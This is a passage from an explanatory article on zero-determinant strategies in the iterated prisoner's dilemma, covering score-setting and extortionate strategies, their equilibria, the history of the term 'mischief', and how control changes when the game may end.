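These formulas hold whenever the graph has four corners, as it does with the usual payoffs. X's score can then range from 1 to 4.33 if K = 1, from 0.75 to 3.67 if K = 2, and from 0.5 to 3 if K = 3. Both ends of the range fall as K rises. X is guaranteed at least P only if K = P, and Y then gets no more than he could have guaranteed himself.

Y can give X any score between these extremes, for example by cooperating at random with a fixed probability. If X plays (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and Y cooperates in fewer than about 7% of rounds, she scores less than the 1 she could guarantee herself by always defecting. She outscores him only if he cooperates in more than about 38% of rounds.

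### Y's indifference

Y decides where in this range X's score falls. Because the line is horizontal, every strategy earns Y the same, so his own score gives him no reason to prefer one point to another. This flatness crashed Press's program. With the sloping relation s_X = 2s_Y − 2, Y instead earns the most by cooperating every time, which is also best for X.

At K = 2, X's best and worst results are almost 3 points a round apart. Y's score is the same either way, so Y's choice between them depends on something else, such as habit, goodwill or spite. If Y watches the gap between the scores, as Axelrod's students did, Y has a reason to defect, because constant defection puts Y 1.25 points a round ahead of X without lowering Y's own score.

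X can give Y an incentive to cooperate if she gives up exact control of his score. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* notes that a player can impose an upper limit on the opponent's score instead of fixing it. One way is to start from a score-setting strategy and cooperate less often after some outcomes. For example, X can lower the second entry of (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to 0.2, so that she usually stops cooperating as soon as Y exploits her. In the long run, she switches from cooperation to defection as often as she switches back, which gives s_Y = 2 − 5v₂, where v₂ is the share of rounds in which Y exploits her. A constant cooperator still gets 2, and X earns 3.67 against him. A constant defector gets only 1.44, less than he would get by cooperating, although X still earns slightly less than 1 against him.

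### Steering Y by changing K

X can also give Y an incentive by making K depend on what he does. Press and Dyson suggested that she could tie Y's score to any property of, say, his last 1,000 moves. If Y adjusts his strategy to earn more, he will develop that property, even if it has no value in the game itself. They described this as "spoofing" a fitness landscape, meaning that X sets artificial rewards so that Y, in trying to earn more, adopts the behavior she wants. On the website Edge, Press compared it to directed evolution, in which experimenters keep adjusting microbes' environment so that the fittest are those that best serve the experimenters' goal.

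Suppose X sets K = 1 + f, where f is the fraction of cooperative moves among Y's last 1,000. The long-run results for three simple opponents are as follows.

| Y cooperates | K | s_X | s_Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In half of all rounds, at random | 1.5 | 2.57 | 1.5 |
| Always | 2 | 3.67 | 2 |

Y now does best by cooperating every time, which earns X 3.67. Y can no longer push X's score below 1 by always defecting. Y also cannot gain by building up a good record and then defecting. At any given K, his current move does not change his score, so defecting only lowers the K he faces later.

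The proof still holds when X changes K during the game. If she keeps a at 0.1, Y's expected total score stays within 10 points of the sum of the K values X has used. She still has to change K slowly, because she can judge Y's behaviour only from averages over many rounds. Press and Dyson also advised her to keep her probabilities away from 0 and 1, so that play settles quickly after each change.

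### Press's treaty

If both players know how to set scores, each controls the other's score. In the Edge discussion, Press proposed that they make a "treaty" in which each agrees to set the other's score to R, the score for full cooperation. If one player's score drops, that player may lower the other's by the same amount for the same length of time, and must then restore it.

With the usual payoffs, X and Y could agree to play (1, ⅓, 1, ⅔). Whatever their opening moves, they soon settle into mutual cooperation, with 3 points each per round. Suppose Y then breaks the agreement by switching to (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1). X's score falls to 2, but Y still gets 3 because X's strategy fixes his score. She can then punish him by lowering his score to 2 for as long as the violation lasted. This doesn't change her own score, which his strategy still determines.

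Press contrasted this with tit for tat, which makes the two scores equal but not necessarily high. A player using tit for tat also retaliates in the round after every defection, leaving no time for reflection. Players who set each other's scores can instead stop to negotiate and settle the penalty later.

However, the threat is weaker than it looks. Neither punishing a violation nor ignoring it lowers X's own score, so her score gives her no reason to punish. The treaty also does not protect a player who sets the other's score to 3, the most generous setting, before the other does the same. If the other player always defected, she would get only 0.5.

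### Why the equilibrium is weak

Suppose that X holds Y's score at K while Y holds X's at L. Neither player can then improve their own score by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies are in Nash equilibrium, as Boerlijst and colleagues pointed out. With the usual payoffs, K and L can each take any value between 1 and 3. Boerlijst and colleagues related this to the Folk theorem, the general result that any feasible pair of scores above what each player can guarantee can arise in some equilibrium of the repeated game. Score-setting strategies produce some of these equilibria with only one round of memory. They cannot produce unequal results such as (4, 1.2), which the theorem also allows, because no score-setting strategy can give an opponent more than 3.

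A Nash equilibrium is strict if a player who changes strategy alone does worse. In this one the player does just as well as before, so neither has a reason to stay. If X abandons the treaty for constant defection, she still receives 3 a round, while Y's score drops from 3 to 0.5. If Y then starts to defect every time as well, Y gains half a point a round and both get 1. Neither player lost anything by their own switch, yet together the switches took the pair from mutual cooperation to mutual defection. For the same reason, Adami and Hintze conclude that a score-setting strategy can be at most weakly stable in a population, since it gives a rival exactly what it gives a copy of itself.

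### Several games, hidden costs and the option to leave

In *Properties of zero-determinant strategies in multichannel games*, Ueda (2025) considers players who play several games at once and care about their total score. If all the games are prisoner's dilemmas, X can hold Y's total anywhere between the sum of the P values and the sum of the R values, which she could do by treating each game separately. She could also combine a prisoner's dilemma with matching pennies, in which each player shows one side of a coin and one of them wins a point from the other if the sides match. Matching pennies has no score-setting strategy of its own, but the combined game has one if R is at least P + 2. With the usual payoffs, the only value X can set is K = 2. Ueda also proves that a combination allows score-setting only if at least one of its games does.

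This restriction applies only to zero-determinant strategies, and X can get around it by tossing a fair coin in every round of matching pennies. Y then expects 0 from that game whatever he does, so she can fix his expected total at any value from 1 to 3 by setting his score in the prisoner's dilemma. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, give a similar example of control by constant mixing that the usual condition misses. They also work out exactly which relations a player can enforce with strategies of any kind. A longer memory adds nothing, because X can enforce any achievable relation using only Y's last move and the probability with which she had planned to cooperate in that round.

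Exact control can fail when scores include penalties that the other player cannot see. In *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*, Liu, Wang and Wu (2026) study a game in which each player has a hidden leaning towards cooperation or defection and incurs a psychological penalty for acting against it. They prove that no zero-determinant strategy exists in this game, but that X can still keep Y's score below a chosen value if the penalty for cooperating against one's leaning differs enough from the penalty for defecting against it. The strategy (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1) helps show why X can still impose a ceiling. It holds Y's visible points at an average of 2, and any penalties are subtracted from that. Y is no longer indifferent between all replies, because he does better when his actions match his leanings, but this favours cooperation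 only if he leans towards it.

If Y can leave the game, X loses all control over Y's score. In *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control*, Kangas (2026) lets Y decide after each round whether to continue, with no further payoff after leaving. X sets Y's score by making corrections in later rounds, and Y can leave before X makes them. For example, if X opens with cooperation, Y can defect once, take 5 points and quit.

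To hold Y at K against every such plan, X would have to give him an expected payoff of exactly K in each round, whichever move he chose. If she cooperates with probability p, he expects 3p from cooperating and 1 + 4p from defecting. The second is always larger, so no p works. Kangas proves that X can still enforce a relation between the two totals, but only by cooperating with the same probability in every round, and that the relation then also involves the expected number of rounds. If she cooperates half the time, three times her expected total plus seven times Y's equals 22.5 times the expected number of rounds. In a match of a given expected length, each point that Y gains therefore lowers her expected total by 2⅓ points. The ratio depends on p, but she always loses at least 1.5 points for each point he gains.

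## Extortion: taking a multiple of the opponent's gain

A score-setting strategy gives Y the same score whatever he does. An extortionate strategy lets him raise his score, but for every point he gains above P, X gains χ points. She chooses χ in advance, and it must be above 1. Press and Dyson call it the extortion factor. The relation she enforces is

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P).

On the graph of possible scores, this relation is a line through (1, 1). If χ is 3, the line moves three points to the right for every point it rises. Because Y can raise his own score, he has a reason to cooperate that he lacks when X fixes his score.

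Extortion depends on where the line crosses the diagonal s_X = s_Y, as well as on its slope. Under the earlier relation s_X = 2s_Y − 2, X also gains two points for each point Y gains. But this relation can be rewritten as s_X − 2 = 2(s_Y − 2), so its line crosses the diagonal at (2, 2), and X falls behind if Y scores less than 2, as X did against a constant defector. An extortioner moves the crossing point down to (P, P). With the usual payoffs, her line has no feasible points below (P, P), so in the long run she never scores less than Y or less than P. She cannot move the crossing point any lower. *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies* (Chen, Wang and Fu, 2022) gives formulas for any crossing point, and one below P would require a negative probability of cooperating after mutual defection.

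### The four probabilities

To enforce the relation, X makes her column in the determinant, (p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄), equal to (S_X − P1) − χ(S_Y − P1) times a positive number φ. Working through the four outcomes gives

p₁ = 1 − φ(χ − 1)(R − P)

p₂ = 1 − φ[(P − S) + χ(T − P)]

p₃ = φ[(T − P) + χ(P − S)]

p₄ = 0

The general formulas in Press and Dyson's paper look slightly different. Chen and Zinger (2014), in *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, trace the difference to a typo that puts φ off by a factor of P − S. It does no harm with the usual payoffs, where P − S is 1 and the strategy becomes

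(1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4), 0).

Because the last entry is 0, X never cooperates after mutual defection. Only Y can end a run of mutual defection, and to do so he has to cooperate for a round while she defects.

If φ were 0, the strategy would be Repeat, which controls nothing. If φ is too large, one of the entries leaves the range from 0 to 1. With the usual payoffs, the second entry reaches its limit before the others, so φ can be at most 1/(4χ + 1). With other payoffs, the third entry can set the limit instead. The bracket in the second formula exceeds the bracket in the third by (χ − 1)(T + S − 2P), so the entry that limits φ depends on whether T + S is more or less than 2P. Chen and Fu (2023) point out in *Outlearning extortioners* that earlier work overlooked this condition, which also decides whether extortion can backfire.

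Like the number a in score-setting strategies, φ affects how closely the scores follow the line but not the line itself. X's expected total above P never differs from χ times Y's by more than 1/φ points. φ can also change where on the line the scores fall. Chen and Fu show that against a given opponent, X's score steadily rises, steadily falls or stays the same as φ grows. For example, if Y alternates between cooperation and defection and χ is 3, X averages 2.62 with φ = 1/26 and 2.73 with φ = 1/13. Against a coin-tosser or a constant cooperator, φ doesn't change X's average.

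### The most that each player can get

The line slopes upward, so both scores are highest where it leaves the graph, on the edge from (3, 3) to (5, 0). Y always cooperates along that edge, and only CC and DC occur. X leaves CC with probability 2φ(χ − 1) and leaves DC with probability φ(χ + 4). The long-run shares of the two outcomes are in inverse proportion to these, which makes them (χ + 4)/(3χ + 2) for CC and 2(χ − 1)/(3χ + 2) for DC. Weighting the payoffs by these shares gives

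s_X = (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ)

s_Y = (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ).

φ has cancelled out. At the other end of the line, Y always defects and both players get 1.

### Tit for tat as the fair limit

If χ is 1, the relation becomes s_X = s_Y, and both formulas for the best scores give 3. The strategy becomes (1, 1 − 5φ, 5φ, 0), with φ at most 1/5. When φ is 1/5, the strategy is (1, 0, 1, 0), which is tit for tat. Smaller values of φ give mixtures of tit for tat and Repeat.

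Tit for tat therefore belongs to the same family as the extortionate strategies, but the results change abruptly as χ rises above 1. Two tit-for-tat players who open with cooperation get 3 each forever. If X instead plays the strategy with χ = 1.01 and φ at its maximum, she defects about once in 252 rounds after mutual cooperation. A tit-for-tat opponent answers each defection with one of his own, and sooner or later both players defect in the same round. Neither cooperates after that, so their long-run scores are 1 each. The same happens for any χ above 1, though it takes longer when χ is closer to 1.

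### An extortion factor of 3

For χ = 3 the largest possible φ is 1/13. Press and Dyson use half of that, which gives

(11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0).

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, derive conditions that make such numbers easy to check. With the usual payoffs, every extortionate strategy has p₄ = 0, p₂ + p₃ below 1, and p₁ = (2(p₂ + p₃) + 1)/3. Here p₂ + p₃ is 10/13, so the third condition correctly gives p₁ = 11/13. The second condition means that, averaged over the two outcomes in which the players made different moves, X cooperates less than half the time.

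An opponent who sees only the moves would struggle to apply this check. Knight and colleagues show a 20-round match in which the strategy for χ = 2, (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0), played an opponent who alternated between cooperating and defecting. The extortioner's observed cooperation rates were 1, 1/5, 3/8 and 0, which do not meet the conditions.

The table gives the long-run results for χ = 3 and what X would have earned against the same opponents by always defecting or by playing her best reply.

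| Y's strategy | s_X | s_Y | X's score if she always defects | X's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5 | 5 |
| Forgiving tit for tat | 2.62 | 1.54 | 2.33 | 3 |
| Coin-tosser | 2.56 | 1.52 | 3 | 3 |
| Pavlov | 2.36 | 1.45 | 3 | 3 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The same strategy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.91 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Against a constant cooperator, 7/11 of the rounds are CC and 4/11 are DC, so X averages 41/11 and Y averages 21/11. Against the coin-tosser, X cooperates in 7/24 of the rounds, and X's surplus over P is 1.56, three times Y's 0.52.

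The matches in the bottom three rows all end in permanent mutual defection. Against tit for tat, this begins on average about nine rounds after an opening of mutual cooperation, and against a constant defector it begins sooner. If X opens by cooperating against a constant defector, she cooperates for two rounds on average before defecting permanently, so she loses 2 points over the whole match and Y gains 8. If she opens by defecting, she loses nothing. Mutual defection between extortioners becomes important in populations.

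With these payoffs X never scores below Y or below P, so of the three kinds of loss, extortion causes only the shortfall from the best reply. That shortfall is 2 points a round against tit for tat, 1.27 against a constant cooperator and 0.44 against the coin-tosser. If X had played tit for tat and opened with cooperation, she would have earned 3 points a round against each of the cooperative reciprocators in the table (tit for tat, forgiving tit for tat and Pavlov).

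Shulman remarks that always defecting also exploits a constant cooperator, so doing this is no special merit of extortion either, and the table shows that constant defection profits more from it. Extortion earns more than constant defection in only one row, against forgiving tit for tat. That opponent answers each act of cooperation with another, and the extortioner cooperates often enough to gain something from this, though she would gain more by cooperating all the time.

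No choice of χ removes the shortfall in general. After mutual cooperation, an extortioner always randomises, cooperating with a probability between ½ and 1. Against an opponent with a fixed memory-one strategy, either one move is better for her at that point or both are equally good, so some simpler strategy that always makes the same move there does at least as well as extortion. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, studied best replies across the whole space of memory-one strategies and found that they are often not extortionate.

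The comparison changes if Y adjusts to X and eventually finds his best reply to whatever fixed strategy she plays. If she always defects, he learns to defect, and she gets 1. If she plays tit for tat or the extortionate strategy, he learns to cooperate, and she gets 3 with tit for tat and 3.73 with extortion. Extortion therefore benefits X only if Y responds by cooperating more than he otherwise would, which depends on how he learns.

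### Why greed limits itself

When χ = 3, X scores 3.73 against a Y that always cooperates. X might try to score more by raising χ, so the next table shows the scores against the same opponent for larger values of χ.

| χ | s_X | s_Y | Sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 5.53 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 5.44 |
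| 100 | 4.31 | 1.03 | 5.34 |
| Limit | 4.33 | 1 | 5.33 |

As χ grows, X's score approaches 13/3, or about 4.33. This is the highest score on the graph that leaves Y with at least 1, so no strategy could earn more against an opponent who insists on the 1 point a round he can guarantee himself. Raising χ from 1 to 3 adds 0.73 points a round to X's score, and all further increases together add only 0.6. The sum of the two scores falls as χ rises, because X raises her share by exploiting Y in more rounds, and a round of exploitation yields 5 points in total where mutual cooperation yields 6.

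Y's incentive to cooperate shrinks much faster. He gains 10/(3χ + 2) points a round by always cooperating instead of always defecting, which is 0.91 at χ = 3 and 0.03 at χ = 100. As χ grows without bound, this gain falls to zero and, as Chen and colleagues observe, extortionate strategies become score-setting strategies, which fix the opponent's score. For instance, if X sets φ to 0.1/χ and keeps raising χ, her strategy approaches (0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0), the score-setting strategy for K = 1.

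A high factor also means that Y loses little by refusing. At χ = 100, Y can lower X's score from 4.31 to 1 point a round while lowering his own by 0.03.

Raising χ can lower X's score even if Y's strategy stays fixed. Chen and Fu describe "unbending" opponents, against whom an extortioner scores less the more she demands. One example is a generous zero-determinant strategy, with which Y bears a fixed multiple of X's loss relative to full cooperation. If the multiple is 2, he enforces 3 − s_Y = 2(3 − s_X), and the scores must lie where this line meets the one X enforces. X gets 2.33 with χ = 2 and 2.2 with χ = 3, and her score falls towards 2 as χ grows, although she would get 3 by being fair. Against Pavlov, a larger χ helps her with the usual payoffs, raising her score from 2.25 at χ = 2 towards 2.67. The best χ for X therefore depends on Y's strategy, which she may not know.

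### Why full cooperation under extortion is not an equilibrium

Suppose X plays (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) and Y has given in and always cooperates, so she scores 3.73 a round and he scores 1.91. His cooperation is a best reply to her strategy, but she could score more by always defecting, which earns 5 points a round against a constant cooperator. Hilbe and colleagues describe this as the extortioner's temptation to defect constantly against the cooperators she has produced. If she does, his score drops to 0, his best reply is to defect too, and both end up with 1.

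Choosing a different best reply for Y does not make extortion part of a Nash equilibrium. Chen and Zinger prove that, when T + S lies between 2P and 2R, a memory-one Y gets his highest score against an extortioner only if he keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation and after X exploits him. Such a Y cannot deter X from exploiting him. Two extortioners are not in equilibrium either, because each could raise his or her own score from 1 to 1.91 by cooperating. Hilbe and colleagues also find no Nash equilibrium that includes the extortioner in a game with five strategies: extortion, tit for tat, Pavlov, always cooperate and always defect.

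*Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* uses the Folk theorem to explain that the same unequal scores can occur in equilibrium. X and Y could agree to repeat a cycle of 11 rounds, with mutual cooperation in seven and X alone defecting in four, and each could threaten to defect forever if the other departed from it. Their averages would again be 3.73 and 1.91. Neither would want to break the agreement, because both would then get only 1 per round. Y would notice an extra defection at once because the cycle is fixed. An extortioner's defections are random, so to hold her to her stated terms, Y would have to track how often she defects over many rounds and stop cooperating if the rate rose.

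Without such a check, the arrangement lasts only if X keeps to her strategy even though it is no longer her best reply. Hilbe and colleagues therefore describe successful extortioners as stubborn.

### When extortion backfires

P is the lowest score on X's line when T + S > 2P, as with the usual payoffs, where T + S = 5 and 2P = 2. If T + S < 2P, players who take turns exploiting each other score less on average than players who always defect. The region of possible scores is then a triangle with (P, P) inside it, and X's line continues below that point. On that lower part, both players score less than P, and X falls short of P by χ times as much as Y does.

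*Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* gives an example with R = 10, S = 0, T = 11 and P = 9. These payoffs still make a prisoner's dilemma, but T + S = 11 is less than 2P = 18. If X chooses χ = 10 and φ = 0.01, her strategy is (0.91, 0.71, 0.92, 0). When Y chooses his moves by tossing a coin, she gets about 6.46 and he gets about 8.75. He is a quarter of a point below P, and she is ten times as far below it. She now incurs all three kinds of loss, scoring 2.29 less than Y, 2.54 less than the 9 she could have guaranteed herself, and 3.54 less than the 10 she would have earned by always defecting.

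The damage comes from the third entry of her strategy, the probability that she cooperates after exploiting Y, which is 0.92. When X exploits Y, he gets 0, which is 9 points below P. The relation she enforces would then require her to be 90 points below P, but she has received 11. Her likely cooperation in the next round brings the totals back into line by giving him a chance to exploit her. The coin-tosser does this by chance. Pavlov does it more reliably, because he always defects after X has exploited him. Against Pavlov she gets 3.87 and he gets 8.49.

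Chen and Fu prove that Pavlov outscores every extortioner when T + S is below 2P, and that the extortioner does worse as the extortion factor χ rises. With χ = 2 in the same game, X scores 5.65 and Pavlov scores 7.33. Raising χ to 10 lowers X's score by 1.78 points a round and raises Pavlov's by 1.16.

Y still does best by cooperating in every round, which gives him 9.11 and X 10.09. However, he might never discover this if he starts from constant defection and changes his behaviour gradually. Press and Dyson calculated that when such a player begins to cooperate occasionally after mutual defection, the effect on his score has the same sign as T + S − 2P. With the usual payoffs and χ = 3, cooperating after 1% of mutual defections raises his score by about 0.011. In the game with P = 9 and χ = 10, the same change lowers it by about 0.026.

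A deliberate opponent could use the lower part of the line as a threat. Usually the worst Y can do to an extortioner is hold both players at P, but here he can push her far below P with only a modest loss to himself. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* calls this extorting the extortioner. The thesis finds a similar weakness in Chicken with R = 6, S = 2, T = 7 and P = 0. A player can guarantee herself 2 in that game, so X might demand that her gain above 2 be ten times Y's. If he then always defects, she gets 0.53 and he gets 1.85.

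In Chicken, the extortioner can protect herself by measuring gains from P = 0 instead, but χ then cannot exceed 3.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, P is already the lowest baseline available. If T + S is below 2P, an extortioner who wants to guarantee herself at least P has to defect in every round instead of extorting.

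## What writers have meant by "mischief"

The title of Lars Roemheld's thesis, *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, names two classes of strategy. Roemheld called a strategy "mischief" if it fixes the opponent's score. Other writers have used the word for extortion, for zero-determinant strategies in general, and for breaking an agreement, so whether a statement about "mischief" is true can depend on whose definition it uses.

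### From a passing remark to a technical term

The word comes from Press and Dyson, who wrote αs_X + βs_Y + γ as a ratio of two determinants and remarked that the equation "allows much mischief", because either player can choose a strategy that makes the numerator equal zero. The remark applies to every zero-determinant strategy, even tit for tat, which only makes the two scores equal. They later discussed score-setting and extortion under separate headings and did not use the word in either section.

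In the June 2012 Edge discussion of Press and Dyson's paper, Sigmund and Nowak praised its "splendidly 'mischievous' extortionate strategies". Here "mischievous" refers only to extortion, since they mentioned score-setting separately.

Press used the word differently in the same discussion. Under the treaty he proposed, each player sets the other's score to R. If one player's score drops, he wrote, the other must be "mischievously violating the treaty". Here the word describes breaking the treaty, which an honest player keeps by setting the other's score as agreed.

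Roemheld turned the word into a technical term in his bachelor's thesis, which he wrote at Heidelberg University in January 2013 and posted on the preprint server arXiv that August. In a section headed "Mischief and extortion", he begins with Press and Dyson's phrase and then divides zero-determinant strategies into two kinds. "ZDmischief" strategies have α = 0, so they fix Y's score. Roemheld chose the name for their "(potentially) malicious character", but noted that the user's own score "will often not be very high".

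"ZDextortion" strategies are those in which neither α nor β is zero, so that both scores appear in the relation. This category is much broader than extortion in the strict sense and includes tit for tat and even the generous strategies, whose users bear the larger share of any loss relative to full cooperation. Roemheld called the relation "unfair" only when χ is above 1 and put the word in quotation marks to show that he meant it metaphorically, but he did not qualify "mischief" in this way.

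The two classes do not always exist in the same games. In Battle of the Sexes, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Roemheld found that with his payoffs, a player could demand an extortion factor of up to 2 but could not fix the other's score. In his version of Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives each player 10, cooperating alone gives 0, and not cooperating always gives 8. The only score X can set for Y in that game is 8, which Y can guarantee himself by never cooperating.

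Outside these definitions, Roemheld used the word more loosely, calling zero-determinant strategies as a whole "new and mischievous knowledge" in the introduction and concluding in the abstract's account of evolution that "mischief is limited by its own malice". That conclusion is based on a chapter about extortion. Extortioners earn only P from one another, so they can't displace a population whose members do better among themselves. The argument doesn't apply to mischief in the technical sense, because two score-setters with K = 3 earn 3 from each other.

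Guo's *Zero-determinant strategies in iterated multi-strategy games* (2014) extended the theory to games with more than two moves. Much of the wording closely follows Roemheld's, including the slip "possibility vectors" for probability vectors. The phrase "allows much mischief" now appears under a heading about setting the other player's score, but a later section, again headed "Mischief and extortion", derives only extortion. One of its results is that in Chicken with R = 1, S = 1 − r, T = 1 + r and P = 0, where r is below 1, the extortion factor cannot exceed (1 + r)/(1 − r), which is 3 when r is ½. Under that heading, the limit seems to apply to mischief too, although a score-setting strategy has no extortion factor.

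### Other names

Most researchers used other names. Adami and Hintze called score-setting strategies "coercive". *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game* (Pan, Hao and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "pinning" strategies. *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* (McAvoy and Hauert, 2016) uses "equalizer" for score-setting strategies and "autocratic" for the whole family.

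| Term | Used by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-determinant | Press and Dyson | Any linear relation that a player forces by making the determinant vanish |
| Autocratic | McAvoy and Hauert | Any linear relation that a player forces, however many moves the game has |
| Equalizer | McAvoy and Hauert | Fixing the opponent's score |
| Coercive | Adami and Hintze | Fixing the opponent's score |
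| Pinning | Pan and colleagues | Fixing the combined score of all the other players |
| ZDmischief | *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* | Fixing the opponent's score |
| ZDextortion | *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* | Any relation that involves both scores, including fair and generous ones |

McAvoy and Hauert preferred "autocratic" to "zero-determinant" because the important feature of these strategies is the relation they force between the players' scores, and the vanishing determinant is only a way to produce it. They also studied games in which players choose any amount from a continuous range, where Press and Dyson's determinant is not available.

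"Pinning" is not quite a synonym for score-setting, because a player can pin her opponents' combined score without setting each opponent's score. In each round of a public goods game, each player either keeps a token or puts it into a pot, which is multiplied and shared equally among the players. With three players and a multiplier of 1.5, each token in the pot returns half a token to everyone. If one of X's two opponents contributes, he gives up one token and the two of them together get one back, so their combined score doesn't change. That score therefore averages 2 plus X's average contribution, and she can pin it at 2.5 by contributing in half of the rounds. She does not control how they divide it. If one opponent always contributes and the other never does, they score 0.75 and 1.75 respectively.

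Adami and Hintze distinguished coercive strategies from extortionate ones, but they described extortion as setting the ratio between the two players' payoffs. Strictly, it sets the ratio between their gains above P. At χ = 3, for example, X's best score is slightly less than twice Y's.

### A label that hardly spread

Outside Roemheld's thesis and Guo's paper, "mischief" appears as a technical term mainly in the name of "ZD-Mischief", a strategy in the Axelrod library, which is an open-source collection of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The library credits Roemheld for the name. The strategy's default settings give (0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0), Roemheld's example, which holds the opponent's score at 1.

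ZD-Mischief is an unusual example of a score-setting strategy because extortionate strategies can approach it as a limit as χ grows. Someone who knew only ZD-Mischief would therefore know only the kind of score-setting that most resembles extortion.

The same library contains "ZD-SET-2", described as "Generous", whose default settings give (0.75, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and hold the opponent's score at 2. The two players differ only in their target and how quickly they respond, yet one's name suggests malice and the other's description suggests kindness. ZD-SET-2 is also not generous in the usual technical sense, because a generous zero-determinant strategy never outscores its opponent, and ZD-SET-2 gets 3.67 against a constant cooperator, who gets 2.

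The library is still in use. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) combines 209 of its strategies with the 63 original entries in a tournament of 272. But the label "mischief" does not seem to have spread much further. For example, *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Malik, 2021) uses the headings "X sets Y's score" and "Extortionate Strategies" for the relevant sections, much as Press and Dyson did.

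### Whether the word fits

The case for calling score-setting "mischief" is strongest at K = 1, where Y gets no more than he could have guaranteed himself, however well he plays. Even then, some opponents score more than they would against a constant defector. A constant cooperator gets 1 instead of 0, and a coin-tosser gets 1 instead of 0.5. When K is at the top of its range, even a constant defector gets 3 points a round.

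X can also harm herself without harming Y. With K = 2, she scores below P against a constant defector, who scores twice what he would against another constant defector.

Score-setting looks almost benevolent in an example from McAvoy and Hauert's donation game, where each player chooses how much to give the other. Suppose a full donation takes 1 point from the giver and gives the receiver 3. To hold Y's average score at 1, X adds 1 to the points he gave up in his last donation, divides by 3, and makes a full donation with that probability. If he gave up 0.5 points, she donates with probability ½, which gives him 1.5 points on average. This returns the 0.5 he gave up and adds 1. The same method could set his score anywhere from 0 to 2.

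Every score-setter takes away Y's influence over his own long-run score. Whether this lowers his score depends on K and on what he would otherwise have earned, so a name that implies malice isn't justified by the mathematics alone. Writers also disagree about moral labels for extortion. Sigmund and Nowak used "mischievous", while Milinski (2021) used nearly the opposite word, "prosocial", in the title *Extortion a prosocial strategy*.

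### Mistaking one class for the other

A single match may not reveal which kind of strategy X is using. For example, the strategy (0.891, 0.691, 0.191, 0.091) holds Y's score at 21/11, or about 1.91. Against a constant cooperator, it produces the same scores as extortion with χ = 3, but against other opponents the results differ.

| Y's strategy | Score-setting: s_X | Score-setting: s_Y | Extortion: s_X | Extortion: s_Y |
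|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Coin-tosser | 2.40 | 1.91 | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Tit for tat | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0.77 | 1.91 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that Y has been cooperating with X and reads that a "mischievous" player's opponent gets the same score whatever he does. If Y thinks "mischievous" includes extortion, he would conclude that he can punish X by always defecting, without lowering his own score. He is right if X is a score-setter, because her score falls to 0.77 and his stays the same. But if she is an extortioner, always defecting lowers his score by 0.91 points a round.

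X could make the opposite mistake. If she reads Roemheld's warning about the user's own score as a warning about extortion, she may think extortion could leave her with less than P. With the usual payoffs, extortion never leaves her below P in the long run.

Claims about equilibrium do not carry over to extortionate strategies either. Roemheld states that any two ZDmischief strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but this would be false for two extortionate strategies.

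Even the term "ZD" can cause this confusion. Adami and Hintze sometimes use it for the whole family, but in their main calculations it means score-setting alone. They report, for instance, that ZD loses an evolutionary contest with constant defectors. In their example, both types get 2 against a score-setter, but against a defector the score-setter gets 0.75 and another defector gets 1. Defectors therefore have the higher average in any mixed population whose members meet at random. The claim would be false if "ZD" meant extortion, because extortioners and constant defectors each get 1 in the long run against either type, so neither has an advantage.

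## Control when the game may end or players make mistakes

The results so far concern long-run averages in an endless game where both players see every move correctly. Real matches end, and people misread each other or make moves they did not intend. An uncertain ending narrows the set of relations that X can force, and errors rule out strict extortion.

### A chance that each round is the last

Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability δ, whatever the players have done. It then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, and a player's score is their expected total payoff divided by this average length. The same formulas apply to an endless game with impatient players, who value a point in the next round as much as δ points now.

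The opening move now counts. The opening round makes up a share 1 − δ of the expected play, and X cooperates in it with some probability p₀. Every other round follows an earlier one, so there she cooperates as her four probabilities p = (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) prescribe. Her overall rate of cooperation, v₁ + v₂, therefore equals (1 − δ)p₀ + δ(p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄). It follows that X forces αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0 if

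δp − (1, 1, 0, 0) + (1 − δ)p₀1 = αS_X + βS_Y + γ1.

When δ is 1, p₀ drops out and the earlier condition returns.

A strategy designed for the endless game no longer works exactly. If δ is 0.9 and X cooperates first and then plays (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1), Y scores 2.65 by always defecting and 2.27 by always cooperating, so Y is no longer indifferent and has a reason to defect. X can restore Y's score to exactly 2 by cooperating with probability 1/2 in the first round and then playing (17/18, 13/18, 1/6, 1/18).

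### How long the game must be

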